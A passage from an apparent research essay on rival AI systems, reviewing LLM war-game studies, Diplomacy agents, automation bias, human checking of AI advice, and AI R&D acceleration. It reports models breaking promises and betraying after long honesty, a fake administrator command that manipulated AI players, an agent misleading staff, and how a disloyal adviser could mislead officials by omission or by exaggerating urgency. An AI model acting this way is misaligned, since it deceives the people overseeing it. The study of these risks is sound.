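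This is a good reply to the claim that automation will make whole wars last minutes, but a weaker one to the flash-war argument, which is about how wars start. A nine-month war can begin with an exchange lasting a few seconds, and the first strikes may do irreversible damage. Some of the delays also exist only because people do the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI to shorten the 72 hours, and find that the main obstacle is access to data that individual units keep in spreadsheets and slides. A and B would not have that problem, though they would still have to move heavy equipment.

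The length of a war between A and B therefore matters more to people hoping to exploit it than the speed of the first strike. They would almost certainly miss the chance to act in the seconds B took to wreck A's cooling. But if A and B then fought for months over chip plants and power supplies, people would have time to organise, unless A could replace its losses as quickly as it did when it rented capacity from C.

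No war has yet been fought mainly between autonomous forces. In Iran, the evidence of very fast targeting concerns the American and Israeli side, but a flash war requires both sides to act fast. Ukraine comes closer because both armies use partly autonomous drones. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 types of Russian equipment and attack after losing its radio link. It also says that seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission in May 2025 and coordinated attacks by themselves. But people still chose the war's aims and directed most of the fighting, and by early 2026 the war had lasted four years.

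## War games and negotiation games with human and AI players

Unlike any war so far, a war game can give both sides fast autonomous forces. Players take the roles of leaders or commanders in an invented crisis and choose what to do, usually in turns. RAND, an American research organisation, described one such game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). To show resolve, the players changed how much autonomy their forces had, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. The game provides an example for the flash-war argument, but one exploratory game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

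### AI players in invented crises

Researchers soon replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight AI-controlled nations deal with each other for 14 turns, each representing one day. In each game, one model ran all eight nations. They tested five models in three starting situations (an invasion, a cyberattack and no crisis) and ran each combination ten times.

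Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jump. Officials who expected tension between A and B to build gradually might therefore get no warning. Nuclear attacks were rare, except with a version of GPT-4 that had no safety training. The models tested are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 newer ones with similar results.

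In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 two-player games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed states. On each of the 329 turns, both players announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In all but one of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No player ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

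Twelve of the games had a deadline, which changed who won. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, officials should be careful with ultimatums, because if they gave A until Saturday to surrender some of its sites, A might attack on Friday night.

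The length of a game depended heavily on which AI systems were playing. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini finished in 16 turns, and GPT-5.2 and Claude in 19. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played to the 40-turn maximum without using a nuclear weapon. People who knew how long one pair of AI systems usually fought could badly misjudge how long another pair would fight.

In every game between a rising and a declining power, players argued for acting before the balance shifted, as Fearon and Van Evera would expect of states. But players of the rising power read in the scenario that their opportunity might not come again, so the games are weak evidence that AI systems would think of this argument unprompted.

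### Does the escalation come from the models or the rules?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the games. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. These players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's players chose moves from a menu. League and Dawson's players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

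League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that so few runs cannot settle the question. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately. If they are right, AI systems with no reason to fight may be less warlike than Payne's results suggest. That would do little to help predict how A and B would act, because they have their own goals and want the same chips, much like Red in the version that ended in nuclear war.

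They also found that AI players sometimes repeat history. In a set of Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Games like these may therefore overstate how much conflicts between AI systems would resemble human wars.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tests single decisions instead of whole games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of answers, but an actual attack in less than 2%.

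The length of Payne's games may explain part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95%, because small risks add up. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap could come from the deadlines, the goals or the presence of an opponent that also escalates.

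The benchmark also shows how hard AI decisions can be to predict. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Even officials who had a copy of A would have to ask it the same question many times to learn what A might do.

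### How human teams differed from AI players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts (214 people) with teams simulated by language models. Each team advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan, but the human and simulated teams did not play against each other. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets, though all three models ordered ships to hold fire unless attacked more often than the experts did.

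The simulated players also agreed with each other too easily. Their choices hardly changed when the researchers described them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, though such traits would presumably affect a real team's choices.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six newer models the same briefings and choices as student teams in four simulations. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guesses would have matched 17% to 33% of the time. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire simulation, which had the most agreement, had only one round. But the second-round results still give little reason to use today's models as stand-ins for officials in a long crisis.

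*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises involving uncontrolled AI agents. In them, 50 current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, and power and water systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

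The participants wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China was the culprit, but if it was an AI agent, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Because they could not do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure.

In the second half, set a week later, the organisers told the participants that AI agents were responsible. The organisers had also written the agents' actions in advance, so the participants faced no penalty for a slow discussion.

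### Pacts and betrayals

Two-player games cannot show whether rivals turn on their allies. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that experiments with two or three AI players are too small to study coalitions. The board game Diplomacy is better suited because it has seven players, each leading a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

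In 2022, Meta introduced two AI programs that play Diplomacy: Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, and Diplodocus, which played a version without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus entered Austria's home territory early on, a move that human players would often treat as an act of war. One human player still avoids Diplodocus's full opening for Germany because that opening relies too heavily on a single alliance. People watching two rival AI systems could similarly mistake unfamiliar cooperation for conflict.

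Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy, but general-purpose models can now play it too. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games, with a small model playing the other six powers. The models broke about 35% to 51% of their promises. Other players usually became less friendly towards a power as its army grew, which should help weaker players find partners against the leader.

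One of the strongest models, OpenAI's o3, kept good relations with other players even when it had a large army. It beat its closest rival by a wider margin when the researchers banned messages, and they suspect that its promises had made it less likely to take land from allies. If so, negotiation can protect weaker players by restraining a strong one.

In the conquest game of *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), AI players won 22.2% of their games when they could negotiate with anyone, but only 12.3% when they could not negotiate at all. Players kept about 71% of their deals, or 77% when each could deal with only one partner. Humans who only watched A, B and C negotiate would probably do worse than humans who took part.

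These rates give a rough idea of how long a pact might last. Suppose two players make a new deal every turn and their pact ends the first time either of them breaks a deal. If players break 29% of deals, the average pact lasts about 3.4 turns, and if they break 35% to 51%, it lasts two to three turns. Many pacts would last longer, since allies may forgive a broken promise and players who deal with each other repeatedly seem more reliable.

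Payne's games show how a betrayal can follow a long period of honest behaviour. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive actions went further than it had announced. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched several nuclear strikes on turn 19. One of the game's random accidents turned the strikes into all-out war. Just before the strikes, Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats. Officials could make the same mistake if they judged the alliance between A and C by how well A and C had kept past promises.

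Duffy and colleagues also tested whether an isolated player could improve other players' attitudes towards it. In each trial, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Each approach got 20 trials. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or sympathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these approaches and changed attitudes more than twice as much.

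This is only weak evidence that a weaker party can benefit from AI rivalry. The six powers ran on a small model that was probably easy to fool, and the test measured how friendly they became but not whether they helped Turkey. A and B would be much harder to trick.

### Turns and hours

A game's rules set how long a turn lasts. In Diplomacy, a turn of movement represents half a year, but Duffy and colleagues' software gave each model 30 seconds to answer. With three rounds of messages and one of orders, a turn could take about two minutes. A pact that held for three turns would therefore last eighteen months in the game but about six minutes in real time. Humans who needed ten days to respond could act within the eighteen months but not within the six minutes.

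Rivera and colleagues had each turn represent a day and assumed that every action took effect at once. Repairs to A's cooling would take time. For the model of usable openings, these games are some evidence that AI rivals would create openings (n), but they cannot be used to measure how long the openings would last (w).

### A better test

A more useful experiment would let AI rivals play in real time while a human team tried to intervene. Three models from different developers could each run simulated data centres, factories and power supplies, with conflicting goals and freedom to propose any move. Repairs and deliveries would take realistic amounts of time. The human team would represent several governments, control some of the power stations, and see only what outsiders could see, such as electricity use and shipments. Organisers would record separately when the team noticed a split among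 the AIs, understood it, decided what to do and acted.

The organisers would also vary the delay before a human action took effect. They could use the method of Duffy and colleagues, who save a game at an important moment and replay that moment 30 to 120 times. This uses about one-eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games. Whenever two AI players fell out, the organisers could save the game and replay it with the same human action arriving after an hour, a day or ten days, or not at all. A hundred replays at each delay would measure, to within about ten percentage points, how often the action helped. The organisers would need to do this for many splits, because any one could be unusually long or short.

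The results would also test the model's exponential distribution. If that distribution is right, an action that arrives in time in 80% of cases if it takes five days should arrive in time in 64% if it takes ten and 41% if it takes twenty. A slower decline would favour the version of the model with a few very long windows.

In some sessions, A and B should have no real split, only routine maintenance or a staged quarrel, so that a team that always intervenes does badly. In others, the AI players should be able to read the team's messages, which would show how much the team's plan reduces the time it has to act when the AIs can see it. Sessions with human players would have to last at least a week, with normal working hours, because a two-hour exercise leaves out nights, weekends and times when ministers are away.

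Today's models are probably less capable and less secretive than A and B would be, so a human team that beat them might still be too slow for A and B. A team that was too slow even for today's models would have little chance against stronger ones.

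## Experiments on human supervision and reliance on AI advisers

A human team that is too slow for A and B could ask an AI adviser for help, but this creates a dilemma:

1. Without help, people take days or weeks to respond, and a conflict between AI systems may end sooner.
2. An AI adviser can compare the evidence and recommend a plan within minutes.
3. People cannot be sure that the adviser is sound (its advice is good) or loyal (it is not working for A, for B or for itself).
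4. They can check the advice, but checking uses up the time that the adviser saved.

In the invented case, an adviser might have told officials on Tuesday afternoon that A was weak. If they had then spent two days confirming this, they would have been no better off on Thursday than without the adviser.

How serious this is depends on how well people judge advice in a hurry and how long a useful check takes. Researchers have measured both, mostly in low-stakes experiments with volunteers.

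### Judging advice in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25%, and those who knew most 16%.

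Switching was sometimes reasonable. People averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want advice.

Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice on the easier pictures was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the other group. The researchers suspect that military training explains the difference but cannot prove it.

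They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust of AI, because only people who changed their answer counted as following the advice. Someone who already had the right answer seems to have counted as rejecting it.

Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, whether or not they had a time limit, but their errors were larger when they had one.

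Experts are also less prone to automation bias on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks they knew, while many of the nine tested paid volunteers who had little reason to care about the results. Officials would care a great deal about a conflict between A and B, but none would have handled one before.

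Humans would also need to be able to say when they did not yet know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films. The AI provided in the experiments nearly always got these details wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

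Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones helped only a little. When reminded of the payment before every question, people who had AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. The stakes were ten cents a question, so this is weak evidence about a decision that could start a war. Still, it suggests that officials should record what they believe, and how sure they are, before they see the adviser's answer.

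### Supervising an AI agent

Checking a plan is harder than identifying an aircraft, because a plan can look right and still contain a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use an AI agent to write short programs. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. People found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence that the program was correct at four or five out of five.

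The successful cases took 10.8 minutes on average and the unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra five minutes probably went to repairs, but people who found defects also spent more of their time not typing, which is consistent with careful reading. Advanced programmers fixed more of the defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a program that had openly failed, but only one of eleven when the agent had produced one correct program in between. People might therefore give little scrutiny to an adviser that has been right for the past few hours.

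Professionals also take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

The amount of checking an adviser needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without supervision differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

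### How strongly an adviser could persuade people

A disloyal adviser would try to influence the people who checked it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Elite debaters, who had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised listeners' agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Practising against the AI did not close the gap.

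The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 at once. The researchers think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make. Listeners were almost completely unable to tell when those claims were false.

Officials could therefore limit an adviser to short messages without slowing its analysis, but they would then have less evidence to check.

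The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, which would be too late to help officials who had to choose between A and B the same afternoon.

Covert persuasion in everyday use appears much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, support had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, whereas a single open attempt at persuasion moved it by the equivalent of 21 points.

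The subject never came up for 40% of the people the covert chatbot was meant to persuade, so it had few chances to influence them. Officials would ask a crisis adviser about A and B repeatedly, so the larger figure is probably the better guide. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose an issue on which few people had firm views.

People can also like an adviser without acting on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet gave no more or less to charity after talking to either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, by contrast, the AI raised giving more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. That AI was instructed to get donations, just as a disloyal adviser would be trying to get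 a particular decision.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people took advice from an AI with a hidden and harmful aim. Those who saw live warnings about its tactics moved 78% less towards that aim. The warnings mostly concerned emotional manipulation, such as flattery, so they might miss an adviser that gave false figures for A's reserves without emotional appeals. Officials would also have to trust the warning system.

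### When checking pays

Suppose an adviser recommends an action. With probability q the advice is sound and humans gain G, and otherwise they lose L. As in the model of usable openings, the chance that a window of mean length w is still open after a response time r is e^(−r/w). If doing nothing is worth zero, following the advice is worth

e^(−r/w) × [qG − (1 − q)L].

Suppose G is 1 and L is 2, since a wrong move against A could do more harm than a right one does good. Advice that is sound 60% of the time then has an expected value of −0.2 before the time factor is applied. Responding faster does not help, because the expected value is still negative. The advice has to be sound more than two-thirds of the time to be worth following.

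A check that takes time c multiplies the value by a further e^(−c/w). If a one-day check raises q to 0.9 and the window averages two days, the value becomes 0.7 × e^(−1/2), or about 0.42. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the factor for r because it is the same in every column.

| Mean window | Act at once, 60% sound | Act at once, 80% sound | Check for a day, then 90% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
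| 10 days | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 days | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 day | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 6 hours | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

With the better adviser, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 56% of the mean window. With the worse adviser, officials should never act without checking, but in a six-hour window the check leaves them with almost nothing.

Officials who think their adviser is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, will wrongly skip the check in a one-day window. They will expect to gain 0.4 but will lose 0.2 on average. The experiments on confidence suggest that this mistake would be common.

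The value of 0.42 also assumes that people can repair bad advice. If they can only reject it, they will sometimes do nothing, and the value is at most 0.28. Reaching even 0.28 requires them to catch five-sixths of the bad advice. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants dealt with 39% of the hidden defects, and at that rate a one-day check would be worth only 0.07.

### Would several advisers be safer?

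Officials could ask several AI systems and act only when most of them agree. This works well if the systems make different mistakes. If the errors of every pair of advisers have a correlation of ρ, the average of N answers is as informative as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Three such advisers are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. Among human forecasters the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are worth about two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65.

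A majority vote of AI models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

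Similar training text is a likely cause of the errors that AI advisers share, and buying from different companies does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differ. Officials could instead choose advisers by measuring how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way agreed on the same wrong answer less often.

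None of these tests included a deliberately misleading adviser. In the invented case, an adviser that secretly favoured A could help it by prolonging the disagreement until Friday afternoon, when A began renting capacity from C, even without winning the argument. Independent advisers would also need somewhere to run, and A and C own all the large data centres in that case.

### Advice that is easy to check, narrow tasks and practice

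Some advice takes much less time to check than to produce. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that AI agents do well at software partly because a program can test the result. Legal work needs a qualified person to check it, and long-term plans can't be checked against a known best answer.

An adviser's claim that A's four sites have lost their cooling is easy to check, as software is, because an engineer can read the meters within minutes. But the decision to cut A's power also depends on the adviser's claim that C will stay out of the fight, which is not as easy to check. A disloyal adviser could also tell officials only true, easily checked facts and leave out one that matters to the decision.

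Another possibility is to give each adviser a narrow task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude misled staff and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic later repeated the test with better models and a second AI as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

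Those models are old, but they show that giving a general-purpose system a narrow job does not by itself keep it within the limits of that job. A simple program that could only compare electricity readings would be much easier to trust. It would help people notice a conflict sooner, but it would not help them understand the conflict or decide what to do.

People could also practise without AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it, and that constant approval requests make them stop paying attention. They recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their expertise.

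The programming experiment gives this some support. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. But those exercises had known answers, and nobody knows the right response to a conflict between A and B. Practice would make checks better and perhaps faster, but it would not let a person keep pace with events that last minutes.

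### The cost of refusing advice

People who distrust AI advisers could do without them, but the objection is that this gives up control too, because A, B and C would settle the conflict before humans had decided anything. Advice can also prevent mistakes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer after talking to an AI, though a more flattering AI gave the right answer less often. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected accurate data.

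The earlier calculation favours refusal because it treats inaction as free. Suppose instead that humans lose D whenever a window closes before they act, perhaps because the winner takes over more of the power grid. Following the advice is then better than refusing it if

qG − (1 − q)L > −D.

If D is 0.5, even unchecked advice that is sound 60% of the time is worth following, because an average loss of 0.2 is smaller than a loss of 0.5. A one-day check is better still if the window averages more than about 17 hours. If the average is shorter, following the advice unchecked is the least bad choice.

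This is a strong argument when inaction really is that harmful, but officials might have only the adviser's word that it is. A disloyal adviser would have reason to exaggerate D and insist that there was no time to check. A good record would not prove the adviser loyal either, since a betrayal can follow a long period of honesty, as in Payne's war games.

Officials can partly avoid the choice by starting with steps they can undo. If a mistake subtracts only 0.5 instead of 2, acting on unchecked advice that is sound 60% of the time is worth 0.4 on average. In the invented case, the officials could have checked the adviser's report while crews were driving to the substations, so the check would have delayed them only if it took longer than the drive.

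## Forecasts and industrial data: would physical bottlenecks slow AI rivalry?

The crews in the invented case need a night to drive to the substations, and no adviser can make the drive faster. A and B also depend on slow physical steps. B can wreck the cooling at four sites within minutes, but A then needs someone to make, deliver and install new equipment. In the formula for how much a rivalry speeds up, such steps make up f, the share that no AI can hurry. Industrial data give some idea of how large f might be.

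### What changes in seconds and what takes years

Rival AI systems would not need to build anything to make agreements, send payments, launch cyberattacks or copy models. European rules give banks ten seconds to deliver an instant payment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread from one machine to several groups of machines in half a day. But a copied model needs chips and electricity to run, and adding those takes much longer.

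| Item | Typical time | Example or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or car factory in China | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 | Tesla's Shanghai plant made trial cars after 8 months |
| Robot or car factory in the West | 2 years or more | Converting an existing car plant takes 6–10 months |
| Advanced chip plant | About 3½ years | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, 2021 to 2024 |
| Data centre | 4 months in an existing building, often 2 years from scratch | xAI's Memphis site took 122 days in 2024 |
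| Grid connection for a US power plant | About 5 years from application to operation | Plants that opened in 2023 |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years from order to delivery | Orders in 2024 |

The factory figures come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Waits for grid connections and transformers vary with demand and may have changed since.

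Some of these waits are administrative rather than physical. Much of the five-year wait for a grid connection is spent on studies, permits and queueing behind other applicants, all of which a system that had taken over an industry could ignore. xAI avoided part of the wait by running mobile gas turbines beside its data centre. A's unavoidable delay is therefore shorter than the table suggests, perhaps months for power and data centres. Chip plants are harder to speed up because their machines come from a few specialised suppliers and engineers need many months to get them working together.

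Weapons fall in between. Denain and Rivière calculate that US tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year at its fastest in the Second World War, while American and European output of artillery shells grew by 70% a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Drones are the exception, as Ukraine started with workshops that had no factory lines and reached more than two million small attack drones a year. An AI system that lost its arsenal might therefore replace cheap drones long before it could replace anything that required a new factory.

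### Which openings would last

When A loses a fifth of its capacity, rebuilding could take months, and humans would have most of that time to act if A had no other way to recover. But A can also rent capacity from C. If rebuilding takes 120 days on average, a deal with C takes 3.5 days on average, and either could be completed on any day, A recovers in an average of 3.4 days. To have months to act, people would have to prevent the deal, for example by cutting the data links between A and C or by paying C not to rent to A.

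Two allied AI systems, A and B, can end a split in seconds by agreeing on new terms. But A cannot replace B's chip plants for years, so the dependence behind the split will remain. It gives them a strong reason to reconcile, and it also means they will have the same thing to quarrel about next month. People who missed one quarrel could prepare an offer before the next one starts.

Physical bottlenecks might or might not slow an open conflict. It would probably begin with cyberattacks, and if B took over A's control systems on the first day, the contest would end before construction times mattered. If neither side could do that, they would fight with the machines they already had, and after a few weeks the outcome would depend on which of them could replace its losses.

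Even rare physical damage can help humans, because a few long openings can supply most of the usable ones. Suppose the rivalry in the worked example runs 60 times faster, and one opening in a hundred involves damage that takes an average of 60 days to repair and that no deal can offset. Humans would then have about one usable opening a year instead of one about every 180 years.

### Faster AI research at Anthropic

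Construction times matter less if A can make up for lost hardware with better software. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how fast software is improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

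The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

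Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers have become. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A model's ability depends on its training computing power and how efficiently its software uses that power. Growth in training computing power did not speed up enough to explain the change, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

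If that is right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, and the main reason is hardware. The square root is an assumption, though a common one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives hardware an even larger role. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

With ten times the labour, progress is about 3.5 times as fast if computing stays the same, and about 4.8 times as fast if the company also doubles its research computing. A company with much more productive researchers would want to buy more computing for them, and Tadepalli argues that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

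For A, both terms depend on data centres, because its researchers are AI systems that run there too. If A lost a fifth of its computing, its research would slow by about a fifth. It could still recover without building anything. If its software doubled in efficiency every year, A would make up for the loss in about four months, or in twelve days if the software improved ten times as fast. B and C would be improving as well, so A would not regain its lead this way, but it might regain enough capacity to defend its power supply against humans.

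METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast they act in a dispute. Faster improvement would matter to A and B mainly because it shifts power between them, and alliances between states break more often after such shifts. Outsiders may also learn of a shift late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

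### When might AI take over AI research?

METR's assessment changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

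Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and a third extends Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated. The earliest date comes from the group's existing model, using only the runs that match the acceleration METR reported. Several of the methods depend on information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

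The forecasts also changed suddenly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates. In each of the group's forecasts at that time, the acceleration they now infer for November had less than a 4% chance. They may be right to have changed their minds, but their forecasts could change again, since a single report was enough to move them this far.

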